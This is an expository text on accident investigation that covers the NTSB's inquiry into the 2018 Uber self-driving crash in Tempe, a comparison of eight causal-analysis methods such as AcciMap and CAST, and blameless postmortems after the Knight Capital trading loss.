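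Unlike the hospital teams, the investigators had strong legal powers. The Code of Federal Regulations (2022), in rules that date from 2017, allows them to enter the site of an accident, take wreckage and records, and question anyone with relevant knowledge. They can issue subpoenas, including for personal electronic devices, and a federal court can enforce them. The Board has the first right to see the evidence and interview witnesses, and it alone decides how to test the evidence. Its investigation takes priority over those of other federal agencies unless a crime is suspected.

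The Board divides the work among specialists under an investigator-in-charge. After an air crash, as the NTSB describes its teams, one investigator examines the engines, another the wreckage, another the weather, and another the crew's health, training and workload. Road investigations use fewer groups. The one in Tempe included a vehicle automation group, which wrote the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, and there were separate factual reports on Uber's operations and on the onboard recordings. While one specialist was reconstructing how the software had classified Herzberg, another could establish how much sleep the operator had had a chance to get. (It was about seven hours the night before, and the Board ruled out fatigue.)

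### Uber as a participant

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has only about 400 employees and cannot have an expert on every product. It therefore invites organisations that can supply technical expertise to join an investigation as "parties", according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. In Tempe the parties were Uber's self-driving division, two Volvo companies and Arizona's transport department.

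Parties lend technical staff to work under the Board's investigators, and the parties check the factual reports for accuracy. They take no part in the analysis or in writing the final report, but they may propose their own findings and recommendations, which the Board publishes separately. The Code of Federal Regulations bars lawyers from representing a party and, as far as practicable, excludes people directly involved in the accident. A party that reviews its own procedures after the accident must give the Board its findings. The Board can expel a party that withholds information.

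The factual reports go into a public docket, a file that anyone can read and compare with the Board's conclusions. Staff then draft the final report. The Board has five seats, and the president nominates its members and the Senate confirms them. The members vote on the probable cause and on any changes to the draft (NTSB, 2024).

The arrangement gives a company a say on the facts but excludes it when the Board decides what they mean. This is a sensible compromise, but the separation is hard to maintain when the most important facts come from the company's own software. Uber supplied the record of how its software had classified Herzberg, along with a playback of the sensor data. Investigators could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's separate recorders, which agreed, but those recorders could not confirm how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. Uber and Volvo also ran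 the simulations of their own products, and both had an interest in the results. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, did at least provide an outside check on Volvo's braking. It recreated the crash with a dummy, and a standard Volvo either avoided the collision or slowed down considerably.

There is no sign that Uber's data were wrong, but the NTSB explains the software's actions better than their causes. In one passage, the Board attributes the failure to recognise a pedestrian to the lack of a crosswalk. In another, it refers to the general difficulty of identifying objects. Investigators who could run the software themselves might have established why it failed.

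In 2024, Congress added a provision to the U.S. Code's *Inspections and autopsies* section that lets the Board require operators, manufacturers and their suppliers to hand over recordings and the information needed to interpret them. The Board can also demand design and performance data for its own physics-based simulations, though it would still need people who could understand the material it received.

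### Probable cause and the criminal case

The Board states its formal conclusion as a "probable cause". In Tempe, this was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the software because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the Board blamed on an inadequate safety culture. The other two were that Herzberg had crossed away from a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine, and that Arizona had not supervised the testing properly. The list leaves out a brick pattern on the central reservation beside the crash site that looked like a footpath, although there were signs telling pedestrians not to cross. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

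The ordering of the Board's conclusion is open to criticism. Most of the Board's analysis concerns Uber and its regulators, yet the conclusion begins with the operator. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the Board can name more than one probable cause, so it could have listed Uber's decisions alongside the operator's.

Hindsight can affect professional investigators too. In a statement attached to the report, the Board's vice-chairman, Bruce Landsberg, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and wrote that only its exact time and place could not have been foreseen. Many of the dangers were foreseeable, but Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times with the same software, and the people running the tests saw a system that nearly always worked.

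Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

The two outcomes are compatible because the inquiries had different purposes. A criminal court has to decide whether the evidence proves beyond reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed a particular offence. A safety investigator can recommend changing anything that made the crash more likely, including legal decisions. Removing the second operator was one of the decisions that mattered most for safety, but it broke no state rule, because Arizona permitted tests with nobody in the car.

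Keeping the inquiries apart is also meant to help investigators get information from companies. If the Board's findings decided who paid damages, a company would have reason to send lawyers instead of engineers and to argue over each sentence. Federal law therefore bars the use of the Board's reports in civil suits for damages, and the NTSB says it does not assign fault or blame.

The separation is only partial. The bar refers to civil suits but not to prosecutions. Anyone, including a prosecutor, can read the docket, and in Tempe the Board relied on phone records from the police. According to the NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, the police or the FBI take over as lead investigators if an event turns out to be a crime. A witness who might go to prison has good reason to be guarded with the Board, whatever its purpose. The Tempe investigators could manage without a reliable account from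 the operator because they had video and logs. In Joan Morris's hospital, much of the explanation lay in assumptions people had never written down, so frightened witnesses would have harmed the investigation far more.

### Who the investigators are

The Board hires people for a specialism, such as engines, highway engineering or human performance. The investigator-in-charge is a senior person with years of experience at the NTSB and in the industry. Specialists take turns being on call around the clock. The Board opened its own training centre in Ashburn, Virginia, in 2003, but its investigators also learn by doing the work repeatedly.

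It is hard to tell how much practice NTSB investigators get, because the Board publishes two very different sets of figures. *The Investigative Process* gives about 1,200 aviation investigations a year and about 60 in all other kinds of transport, while *The Party System* gives about 2,000 and 500. On either count, aviation investigators get much more practice than road investigators. Many of the investigations must be small, but the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Manual* describes major ones with more than 100 technical specialists and as many as a dozen parties.

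A permanent investigative body can apply lessons from one case to the next. Before it reported on Tempe, the Board had found that drivers relied too heavily on automation in two car crashes, in Florida and California. It could also draw on research into pilots and air traffic controllers, and on its own 1997 report on a passenger ship that had run aground. Its investigators therefore had good reason to look beyond one operator's bad behaviour.

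Tempe is weaker evidence that only such a body could have found the problems. After the crash, Uber carried out an internal review and commissioned an external one. The reviews recommended technical changes, better supervision of operators and a proper safety organisation. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored the driver's attention in real time, left Volvo's emergency braking on and no longer delayed its own. Uber evidently could investigate itself once it had a strong enough reason. It also had help from outsiders and from the Board's investigators, who told it about problems as they found them. Before the crash, nobody at Uber had the job of looking for such problems. The Board's more distinctive contribution was a public account that criticised the regulators as well as the company.

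### Recommendations without force

The Board adopted its report in November 2019, 20 months after Herzberg's death. This was within its usual target of 12 to 24 months, but Uber had resumed testing 11 months earlier. The wait probably mattered less to Uber, which had investigators in its meetings, than to its competitors. More than 60 developers had permits to test self-driving cars in California alone.

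The report made six recommendations:

- Two went to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. The Board wanted it to make developers submit safety assessments, which were voluntary, and to evaluate them.
- Two asked Arizona to require a safety plan from developers and have experts review it before issuing a permit.
- One asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to encourage other states to do the same.
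- One told Uber to finish building its safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling risks across the organisation.

None of the recipients had to follow the recommendations. Under the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must answer a recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal, and the Board must publish the answer. The Board sent its recommendations to the regulator on 11 December (NTSB, 2019), and the regulator replied on 6 March (NHTSA, 2020), just inside the limit. Arizona, the association and Uber had no such duty to reply. The Board can only track the responses, grade them with labels such as "Open–Acceptable Response", and repeat its requests.

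The Board can spend years asking for the same kind of change. In 1995 it first called on the transport department to test collision warning systems in commercial fleets. From 2016 it included collision avoidance every year in its list of most wanted safety improvements. When it reported on Tempe in 2019, federal standards still did not require cars to have automatic emergency braking, so Uber had not broken any of those standards by switching off Volvo's system.

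## The same crash analysed by different methods

In *Models and Methods for Collision Analysis*, Stanton, Salmon and colleagues (2019) analysed the Tempe crash with eight methods. They wanted to help choose one to teach investigators at a road investigation body that Britain was considering in 2018, when about 1,700 people a year were dying on its roads. Britain already had such bodies for air, sea and rail. The NTSB had not yet finished its work on the crash, so they relied on its short preliminary report and on news stories.

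| Method | What the analyst produces | What the Tempe analysis contained |
|---|---|---|
| STEP | A timeline with a row for each person or machine | Events from the car leaving the garage to the emergency call |
| Bow-tie | Threats on the left, the dangerous event in the middle, consequences on the right | Six threats, and the defences that failed to stop them |
| Fault tree | A tree of causes below the accident | Three main branches, all ending within Uber or at the roadside |
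| HFACS | A list of failures under four levels | 12 failures, from the operator's phone to Uber's planning |
| AcciMap | Boxes and arrows on levels from equipment to government | 39 decisions, actions and events |
| CAST | A hierarchy of controllers and the flaws in each | Flaws at every level, including missing international standards |
| FRAM | A network of the activities that make up the work | 13 activities, 7 of which went wrong |
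| EAST-BN | Three networks, of tasks, information and people | Faults in 9 of 16 tasks, 8 of 26 pieces of information and 5 of 19 people or things |

STEP and the bow-tie are fairly easy to draw, but neither has a place for regulators, whom the NTSB later criticised. EAST-BN, which Stanton helped invent, starts with an AcciMap and adds the networks. The other five methods represent quite different ideas of what an accident is.

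### Fault trees

An analyst drawing a fault tree puts the accident at the top and works down through the events that could produce it. An AND gate means all the events below it must happen, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Here is a small fault tree with invented numbers. A test car hits a person on the road if its software misses the person AND the operator is looking away, either at her phone OR at the tablet. Suppose the software misses one person in 100, and the operator spends 6% of the time looking at the phone and 4% at the tablet. She can't look at both at once, so the OR gate adds the two figures to get 10%. The AND gate multiplies 0.01 by 0.10, which gives one collision for every 1,000 people the car meets. If the car also has a separate braking system that fails one time in ten, the figure drops to one in 10,000.

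The tree's minimal cut sets are the smallest combinations of events that cause the accident. Without the extra braking system there are two: a software miss combined with a glance at the phone, and a software miss combined with a glance at the tablet. Such a list helps a designer see how many things must go wrong together.

The multiplication is only correct if the events are independent, and in Tempe they probably were not. Suppose engineers improve the software so that it misses one person in 1,000. According to the tree, collisions should become ten times rarer. But if operators come to trust the better software and look away half the time, the rate is 0.001 × 0.5, or one collision in 2,000, which makes the car only twice as safe as before. An analyst who knows about automation complacency can put in the new figure, but the tree doesn't show that she needs to.

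Stanton and colleagues' fault tree had no OR gates, because they were describing a crash that had already happened. They put Herzberg's choice of crossing place, the Volvo's disabled automatic braking and the operator's late reaction under a single AND gate. They added long shifts alone in the car, repetitive work and complacency below the operator's reaction. A fault tree can therefore cover working conditions, although theirs did not extend to the regulators.

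Thomas, an MIT engineer who works on a competing method, argues that fault trees overlook flawed requirements, bad interactions between components, and software errors. The one-second delay before emergency braking is an example of a flawed requirement. The software did what Uber's engineers had designed it to do, so an analyst looking for failures could easily leave out the delay.

### Sorting failures with HFACS

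The Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme (HFACS) turns Reason's Swiss cheese model into a set of headings. Shappell and Wiegmann developed it for aviation. The analyst picks out each failure in the accident reports and files it under one of four levels: unsafe acts, preconditions for unsafe acts, supervision, and organisational influences. Each level has its own categories. An unsafe act, for instance, is either an error or a violation, and a violation is either routine or exceptional.

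In the Tempe analysis, Herzberg's choice of crossing place is a decision error, and the misleading paved area on the central reservation and the disabled braking system are preconditions. Stanton and colleagues classify the operator's television watching as a routine violation, meaning one that has become normal. This is a claim about Uber as well as about her, and there was little evidence for it in 2018. The claim became much more plausible when the NTSB reported that Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone ban.

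The fixed headings in HFACS make it possible to compare many accidents, which is probably the best reason to use it. But the categories overlap. The Tempe analysis lists the operator's heavy workload twice, as "overtasking" under supervision and as "conflicting driver tasks" under preconditions. Uber's failure to identify risky behaviour also appears at two levels. Anyone adding up categories across hundreds of crashes would count such problems twice. The original scheme also has no level for government, although some later versions add one.

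### From the car up to the government

Jens Rasmussen introduced the AcciMap in 1997, using the example of an oil truck that crashed and spilled its load into a reservoir. In his view, people at every level of society, from drivers to ministers, influence safety, mostly through normal decisions.

The analyst first makes an Actor Map, a list of everyone who could have affected the accident. The one for Tempe had 19 entries. She then asks what each of them did or failed to do, writes each answer in a box at the right level of the AcciMap, and draws arrows to whatever it influenced. The standard AcciMap has six levels, but Stanton and colleagues used eight, adding national committees and international influences.

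The upper levels require the analyst to examine why Uber was testing in Arizona. Uber had planned to test in California, but regulators there revoked the cars' registrations in a dispute over permits. Arizona's governor then encouraged the company to test in his state, probably hoping for economic growth. The lower levels cover the paved area, which lay on a direct route to a homeless shelter. People would have wanted to cross there regardless of the small signs, so the analysis led to a recommendation to fence it off.

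An AcciMap records decisions better than the reasons for them. It also has no time axis, so it doesn't show a system drifting from safe to unsafe. This is a serious gap for Tempe, because a box can record that the operator was alone in the car, but the important fact is that Uber used to put two people in the car and removed one.

Stanton and colleagues nevertheless rated AcciMap the best of the eight, and the RAC Foundation's *Models and methods for collision analysis* (2019) passed the recommendation on to Britain's road investigation project. The comparison was not quite neutral. Two of the four sets of criteria came from Rasmussen's own theory, and Stanton and colleagues concede that AcciMap, his method, perhaps unsurprisingly did well on one of them. They scored the practical criteria, such as ease of use, from their own experience. Earlier comparisons in outdoor activities, defence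 and rail also favoured AcciMap, but members of the same team led the first two.

### CAST, step by step

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) to apply her theory of accidents, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a matter of control. People, machines, companies and regulators keep the things below them within safe limits, and accidents happen when this control is missing or inadequate, even if nothing breaks. A controller can be a driver, a computer program or a government department. Each one acts on a model of what it controls, and without feedback that model goes out of date.

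Leveson set out the CAST procedure in a 2019 handbook. The software developer Joel Parker Henderson summarises its five steps in Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*. A CAST analysis of the Tempe crash, based on the facts in the NTSB's final report, might go like this.

**Step 1 is to gather the basic information.** The analyst defines the system, the loss and the hazard. The loss is Herzberg's death. The hazard is the state of the system that led to it, a test car driving towards a person without slowing down in time. From the hazard the analyst derives the safety constraint that the car must slow down in time for anyone in its path, with or without a crosswalk. The constraint mentions crosswalks because Uber's software could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing where there was none. The analyst also lists the events without assigning blame, examines the physical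 equipment and writes down questions for later. The Volvo's brakes were not the problem, so most of the questions would be about why no person or system used them sooner.

**Step 2: the control structure.** The analyst draws the controls that existed to prevent this hazard. The software and the operator could both brake. Uber's engineers controlled the software through its design, and its managers controlled the operators through training, rules and shifts. Arizona and the federal regulator were above Uber in this structure. Every control, such as the phone ban, needs feedback from the level below, such as the video from the car. A missing control or missing feedback in the drawing is often the first sign of a problem.

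**Step 3: each controller.** According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Analyzing Accidents and Incidents with CAST*, a set of lecture slides, the analyst should record each controller's responsibilities, its unsafe actions, the context, and the flaws in its model of the situation. For four of the controllers in Tempe, part of this record might read:

| Controller | Unsafe action or omission | Why it made sense at the time | Missing feedback |
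|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's software | Did not brake in time | It predicted that Herzberg would stand still or follow the lane, and Uber had added a delay to avoid needless hard braking | Her earlier positions, which it discarded whenever it reclassified her |
| Operator | Watched her phone | She had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the software nearly always coped | A warning as soon as the software registered an emergency |
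| Uber's managers | Cut the crew from two to one | The new tablet made recording easier, and more cars could run | Regular checks of the video from the cars |
| Arizona | Allowed testing without reviewing a safety plan | The governor wanted the investment | A safety plan from Uber |

The third column is the most valuable part of the exercise. It applies local rationality to managers and officials as well as to the operator. Henderson's summary suggests searching the draft for "should have", "could have" and "if only" as a quick check for hindsight.

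In step 4, the analyst examines the structure as a whole, looking for problems that run across the controllers in areas such as communication, culture, economics and change over time. In Tempe, the safeguards depended on each other. Uber's braking delay relied on the operator, the operator relied on the software, and Uber had turned off the Volvo system that could have backed up both. Each decision looks less reckless if one assumes another safeguard was working.

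An analyst looking at change over time would examine Uber's switch from two crew members to one. The tablet could take over some of the recording, but a second person would probably also have noticed a colleague watching television, so Uber may have removed a control without realising it.

**Step 5: recommendations.** Each recommendation needs somebody responsible for it and a way to check whether it worked. Uber could have made the software warn the operator immediately, and required a safety review before anyone removed a person or a safeguard. Uber was relying on operators to be attentive, and it already had the video to test this. Somebody outside the operations department could have checked a random sample each week and reported how long operators looked at the road. This would have followed Leveson's advice to write down the assumptions behind a design and keep testing them.

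CAST has a companion method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which is used before an accident. If the company did an STPA, the investigator can check whether the analysis missed the accident scenario, whether the company identified the scenario but did nothing effective about it, or whether the system changed after the analysis.

Stanton and colleagues, using the earlier evidence, concluded from their CAST analysis that the failures in Tempe were mainly in control rather than feedback. In the table above, all four controllers lacked important feedback, which suggests a different answer. The conclusions differ largely because the NTSB's later work revealed the unwatched video and the discarded positions.

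CAST has been popular for large and complicated failures. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) lists uses on the Boeing 737 Max, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the 2008 financial crisis, and proposes it for AI incidents too. Supporters of CAST sometimes oversell it. Henderson's summary contrasts it with root-cause analysis, which supposedly looks for a single straightforward cause, but the Hong Kong hospitals' reports averaged more than two causes each.

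The control structure takes time and knowledge to draw, and Stanton and colleagues point out that relations between organisations are not always hierarchical. Arizona, for example, was competing for Uber's business as well as regulating it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, warns that a STAMP analysis is valid only within the boundary the analyst draws, and that the more detailed it is, the more easily people mistake it for proof that the system is safe.

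### FRAM and ordinary work

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), developed by the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, assumes that people always vary how they work, and have to. This usually does no harm, but occasionally several normal variations coincide and reinforce each other, which is the "resonance" in the name.

The analyst lists the functions, or activities, that the work requires, such as "monitor the road". For each one, she notes what starts it, what it produces, what must be true beforehand, what resources it uses, what controls it and how much time is available. She then describes how each function normally varies and how these variations could affect other functions. Finally, she looks for ways to monitor or reduce the dangerous combinations of variations.

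Stanton and colleagues marked 7 of 13 functions as having gone wrong, including reading the crossing sign, classifying the pedestrian and monitoring the road. This makes the network much like a list of failures. An analysis closer to Hollnagel's idea would start from nights when nothing went wrong. The operator had to look down to log problems on the tablet, and the road would usually have been empty during a glance of a few seconds. The software may often have reclassified an object without any consequence. People no doubt crossed safely at the paved area on other nights, but on 18 March all three things happened within six seconds.

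Such an analysis needs evidence about normal work, which reports on a single crash rarely contain. Uber's archive of in-car video would have been excellent evidence. Stanton and colleagues also fault FRAM for leaving out government and regulators, but this omission may have more to do with how people use FRAM than with the method itself, since an analyst could add "permit road tests" to the list of functions.

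Hollnagel, who invented FRAM, and Leveson, who invented CAST, disagree about what safety engineers do now. Hollnagel thinks they practise what he calls Safety-I, which he contrasts with Safety-II, an approach that pays attention to how work normally succeeds. Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that his Safety-I has very little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years.

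### Would a second analyst agree?

If two trained people analyse the same crash with the same method and come to different conclusions, the conclusions depend on the analyst more than on the crash. Researchers call agreement between analysts reliability, and they call a method valid if it finds the real causes. Stanton and colleagues describe reliability and validity as arguably the most important tests of a method, and found "scant, if any" information about either for most of the eight methods. Their own comparison can't supply that information, because one team produced all the analyses.

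Even where figures exist, a percentage of agreement can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two analysts sort 100 contributing factors into "individual" and "organisational" and agree on 70. If each puts half the factors under each heading, they would agree on about 50 by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for this, divides the agreement beyond chance (70 − 50 = 20) by the most there could have been (100 − 50 = 50). The result is 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

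This works for HFACS, which has fixed categories. It is much harder to apply to an AcciMap, because analysts may not agree on which factors to include, let alone on the arrows between them. Stanton and colleagues expect fixed categories to improve reliability, and Salmon and other researchers have developed them for AcciMaps of outdoor activities and lorry crashes. But analysts may then force an unusual cause into a category that doesn't fit.

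Even high agreement between analysts would not show that their analysis was sound. The hospital teams that kept recommending training were quite consistent. Two analysts who both end their analysis at the operator's phone use would agree perfectly, but they would miss Uber's decision to leave her alone in the car.

### "What you look for is what you find"

In *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find*, Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel (2009) examined eight manuals for accident investigators and found that each contained assumptions about how accidents happen. All eight used what the researchers call complex linear models, in which several lines of causes, rather than a single chain of events, lead to the accident. The manuals generally covered people, technology, organisation and information. The researchers concluded that the causes an investigation identifies reflect the manual's assumptions,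 and that these causes typically become the list of things to fix. Because they studied manuals, their evidence is stronger on what investigators are supposed to do than on what they actually do.

When she introduced STAMP, Leveson (2004) similarly argued that an accident model affects which data investigators collect as well as which causes they name. The model can narrow what they consider, or lead them to consider things they would otherwise leave out.

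Both effects are visible in the analyses of the Tempe crash. Those with no level for government omit Arizona's lack of rules. The AcciMap has eight levels, and Stanton and colleagues list recommendations for all eight, 21 in total. They advise international bodies to develop standards for vehicle automation and for road testing, and then advise national committees to do the same. The crash itself seems unlikely to have justified both recommendations, but an analyst who has a level to fill will usually find something to put there.

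An investigation's results depend on more than the method. An article published by the Institution of Chemical Engineers points out that many factors can constrain an investigation, even when those in charge promise to be thorough. In *What you find is not always what you fix*, Lundberg and colleagues (2010) found that investigators' recommendations also depend on considerations other than the causes. An analysis can therefore identify a cause correctly and still have no effect on it, as when the hospital in Peerally and colleagues' example knew about the second lens and put up a poster.

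### Why investigators keep to simpler methods

Researchers have written a great deal about systemic methods, which explain an accident by interactions and controls across a whole system. *What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) names AcciMap, HFACS, CAST and FRAM as the four in wide use in the research literature. Practitioners seem to prefer other methods. For their comparison, Stanton and colleagues took the systemic methods from the literature and added STEP and the bow-tie after talking to investigation experts. This is weak evidence, but it fits their complaint that hardly anybody uses a systems approach to investigate crashes involving ordinary cars.

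Cost is an obvious reason. Stanton and colleagues accept that Britain could not afford an AcciMap for each of its 1,700 annual road deaths, and propose reserving them for crashes with several deaths and for recurring types of crash. The evidence is also harder to get. Police and others collect data mainly on drivers, vehicles and roads, so an investigator who wants to fill in the upper levels of an AcciMap has to find out what a ministry or a head office decided, and may have no right to ask.

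Habit probably matters too. When Sweden's nuclear regulator published a survey of the alternatives, Hollnagel and Speziali's *Study on Developments in Accident Investigation Methods* (2008), the country's nuclear industry had been using the same method since the 1990s. There can be good reasons to keep a method, because an organisation that changes it has to retrain its staff and can no longer compare new incidents with old ones. A hospital or a car company also may not want 21 recommendations when more than half of them are for somebody else. And few people who run incident reviews have enough influence to do what Henderson's summary advises for introducing CAST: use a major loss as an opportunity for change, get the support of top management and make the investigators independent of the department involved.

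### The facts the methods had in common

All eight analyses of Tempe include the disabled Volvo braking. None could include Uber's one-second delay, because the NTSB had not yet published it. Several describe the road as unlit, and the 21 recommendations include better lighting, although the NTSB had found on a night visit to Mill Avenue that the car's video was misleadingly dark. If an analyst starts with a wrong fact, changing the method of analysis will not correct it.

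The choice of method affects how far from the crash the analyst looks, which could help an inexperienced investigator considerably. A manager filling in a blank AcciMap would at least have to think about Arizona's role, which five whys about the operator might never reach. But she would still need to know how to get the software's logs, when to distrust a video and how to ask an engineer about a design decision that now looks terrible. She would also have to decide which causes mattered most, because an AcciMap with 39 boxes does not rank them. The members of the NTSB had far better evidence and still had to settle their own order by a vote.

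## The Knight Capital trading loss and blameless review in software

Software companies usually investigate their own failures, in a meeting led by a colleague. Many use blameless review, promising not to punish honest mistakes so that people will describe everything they did. The engineer John Allspaw, one of its best-known advocates, showed what such a review needs by criticising the official account of Knight Capital's trading loss.

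### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about 10% of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012 its software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. The main public account is the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share trading.

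The trouble was in SMARS, a program that split each customer's order (the "parent") into smaller "child" orders for the exchanges. The New York Stock Exchange was opening a new scheme for small investors on 1 August, and Knight wrote new code so that its customers could take part. The engineers intended this code to replace an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. They also reused Power Peg's flag, a marker on an order that determined which function the software ran. An order with this flag would run the new function on a server that had the new code, but would run Power Peg on any server that didn't.

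By then Power Peg was dangerous because it no longer counted the shares traded for each parent order, so it could not stop when the order was full. In 2005 engineers had moved the counting to another part of SMARS, and nobody had tested whether Power Peg still worked without it.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code in stages on its eight SMARS servers, and a technician missed one. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

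At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system began sending emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30, and nobody acted on them. Seven servers then handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth kept sending child orders for parent orders that had already been filled.

Staff looked for the fault while the system was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This made things worse, because orders with the reused flag then ran Power Peg on those servers too. The 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The loss took the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive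 trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The trades also affected other investors by moving the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%.

Knight settled for $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC (2013) called the case its first enforcement action under the market access rule, adopted in 2010, which requires brokers to control the risks of trading directly on the exchanges.

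### What the engineers did not do

Several of the SEC's findings describe what Knight could have done. Double-checking the installation could have revealed the missing server, a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the loss, and retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have shown that the counting no longer worked. These claims are plausible, but Allspaw (2013), in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident*, objected that such statements are counterfactuals, descriptions of events that never happened, and so cannot explain why people did what they did.

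Allspaw, then a senior engineer at the online marketplace Etsy, went through the document almost paragraph by paragraph and warned other engineers not to treat it as a postmortem. The SEC had compared Knight's conduct with its rules, which is a regulator's job, but had said very little about what the engineers were trying to do, what they could see and why they trusted their systems.

The SEC calls the 97 emails a potential opportunity to fix the problem, but it also reports that Knight had not designed them as alerts and that staff generally did not read them. Allspaw asked whether the same emails had arrived on other days, whether the people who received them had any reason to trust them, and whether the finding would read differently if there had been one email, or 10,000.

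Removing the new code looks foolish only to someone who knows about the flag. Engineers who see a fault just after a release often go back to the previous version, and Knight's engineers tried much the same remedy. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter in the company's book on running large services, describes an engineer whose release took down a critical service. He rolled it back immediately, the outage lasted four minutes, and thousands of colleagues applauded him at a company meeting.

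Allspaw (2019) later made a similar point about stopping the system altogether. Critics had called Knight's staff reckless for not halting trading immediately. When the New York Stock Exchange found a fault in its own systems in July 2015 and halted trading for several hours, The New York Times ran an opinion piece calling the exchange bumbling and irrelevant. These were presumably different critics, but an engineer with a few minutes to decide can still expect criticism for either choice.

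Allspaw is right that the SEC's findings do not explain the engineers' behaviour, but some of his criticism goes too far. A commenter on the post, JC, argued that the SEC had required automatic limits on orders well before the loss, so it was not judging Knight in hindsight. Allspaw answered that the rule required only "appropriate" limits, which ten trading firms would interpret in ten ways. That would be a good defence for a firm whose limit turned out to be too high, but Knight had no automatic firm-wide limit.

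The SEC's section on financial limits contains some of the best clues to what people at Knight could see, but he also passed over it, saying it had little explanatory value. The unwanted shares were building up in an account that also held positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the shares came from. Senior staff noticed the positions on a monitoring screen, but the screen did not show the limits, raised no alarms and fell behind when trading was heavy.

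Investigators also cannot do without counterfactuals. Saying that the reused flag helped cause the loss means that the loss would probably not have happened without it. The NTSB relied on a counterfactual in Tempe when it calculated how long an attentive driver would have had to react. Counterfactuals become risky when investigators use them to explain a person's conduct, or stop at the first one that comes to mind. *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy* (Moore, Morris and Sim, 1998) argues that people mentally "undo" an accident by changing one earlier event, and that this habit leads organisations to try to fix employees instead of their equipment or working conditions. The SEC at least avoided this mistake, since its "could haves" are about Knight's procedures and controls, and it never suggests that the technician should have been more careful.

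### A second story about the eighth server

David Woods and his colleagues distinguish between first and second stories of an accident. In a first story, the accident happened because somebody made an error. In a second story, the investigator tries to explain the error by looking for the conditions in the organisation that made it likely.

In its finding about the installation, the SEC said that a written procedure for a simple double-check could have averted the events of 1 August. This is close to a first story, with the company as the careless individual. The second-story version below takes its facts from the SEC. Only the people involved could answer the questions in italics, some of which are Allspaw's.

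> Knight installed the new code on its servers in stages over several days. One of the eight did not receive it, and nobody at Knight realised. *What made the technician think the job was complete: a message from the installation tool, a list ticked off by hand, or something else?*
>
> Other groups at Knight had written procedures for installing code, but there were none for SMARS. *How had earlier installations gone, and had anyone ever suggested a second check?*
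>
> A missed server was dangerous because Power Peg was still on it and the new code reused Power Peg's flag. *Did the technician know this, or did a missed server seem to mean only that one machine would lack a new feature?*

This version still supports adding a double-check. It also suggests stronger actions, such as deleting dead code, giving each function its own flag, and having the installation tool block completion until all eight servers report the same version. But one interview could change much of it. If the technician had asked for help and a manager had said nobody was available, the finding would be mainly about staffing.

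Even a second story with all the interviews would reflect somebody's choices about what to include. Richard Cook, a researcher on safety in healthcare, commented under Allspaw's post that an objective postmortem is a fantasy, because investigators choose among many possible chains of causes and tend to list only factors they think somebody can change. He noted that air accident reports do not list gravity as a cause. Allspaw agreed. The case for second stories is therefore that they are more useful and leave out less, and a good investigator will say what is still missing.

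Nobody outside Knight had the job of finding the answers. Allspaw pointed out that share trading has no equivalent of the NTSB. In *Preventing Crashes*, Clearfield, Tilcsik and Berman used the Knight case to argue that the SEC could learn from the airline industry. Knight may have held a thorough review of its own, but outsiders never saw any such review and so could not learn from it.

### Running a blameless review

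Allspaw had explained Etsy's approach on the company's engineering blog in 2012. As *Why Etsy engineers send company-wide emails confessing mistakes they made* summarises it, engineers involved in a failure describe, without fear of punishment, what they did, what effects it had, what they expected and assumed, and what they think happened. Etsy's staff also began emailing colleagues about their own mistakes so that others could avoid them.

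Four years later, *Debriefing Facilitation Guide* (Allspaw, Evans and Schauenberg, 2016) described how Etsy ran the meetings. The facilitator should have had no part in the incident. People close to the event draft a timeline, and before the meeting the facilitator talks privately to anyone who would normally be blamed. In a one-hour meeting, the group spends 35 to 40 minutes going through the timeline. The facilitator asks anyone who proposes a fix during this part to write it down and wait, because early ideas often prove irrelevant once the group has heard the whole account. The group collects ideas for fixes at the end. About two working days later, a few people who know the systems meet to decide which ones are worth doing.

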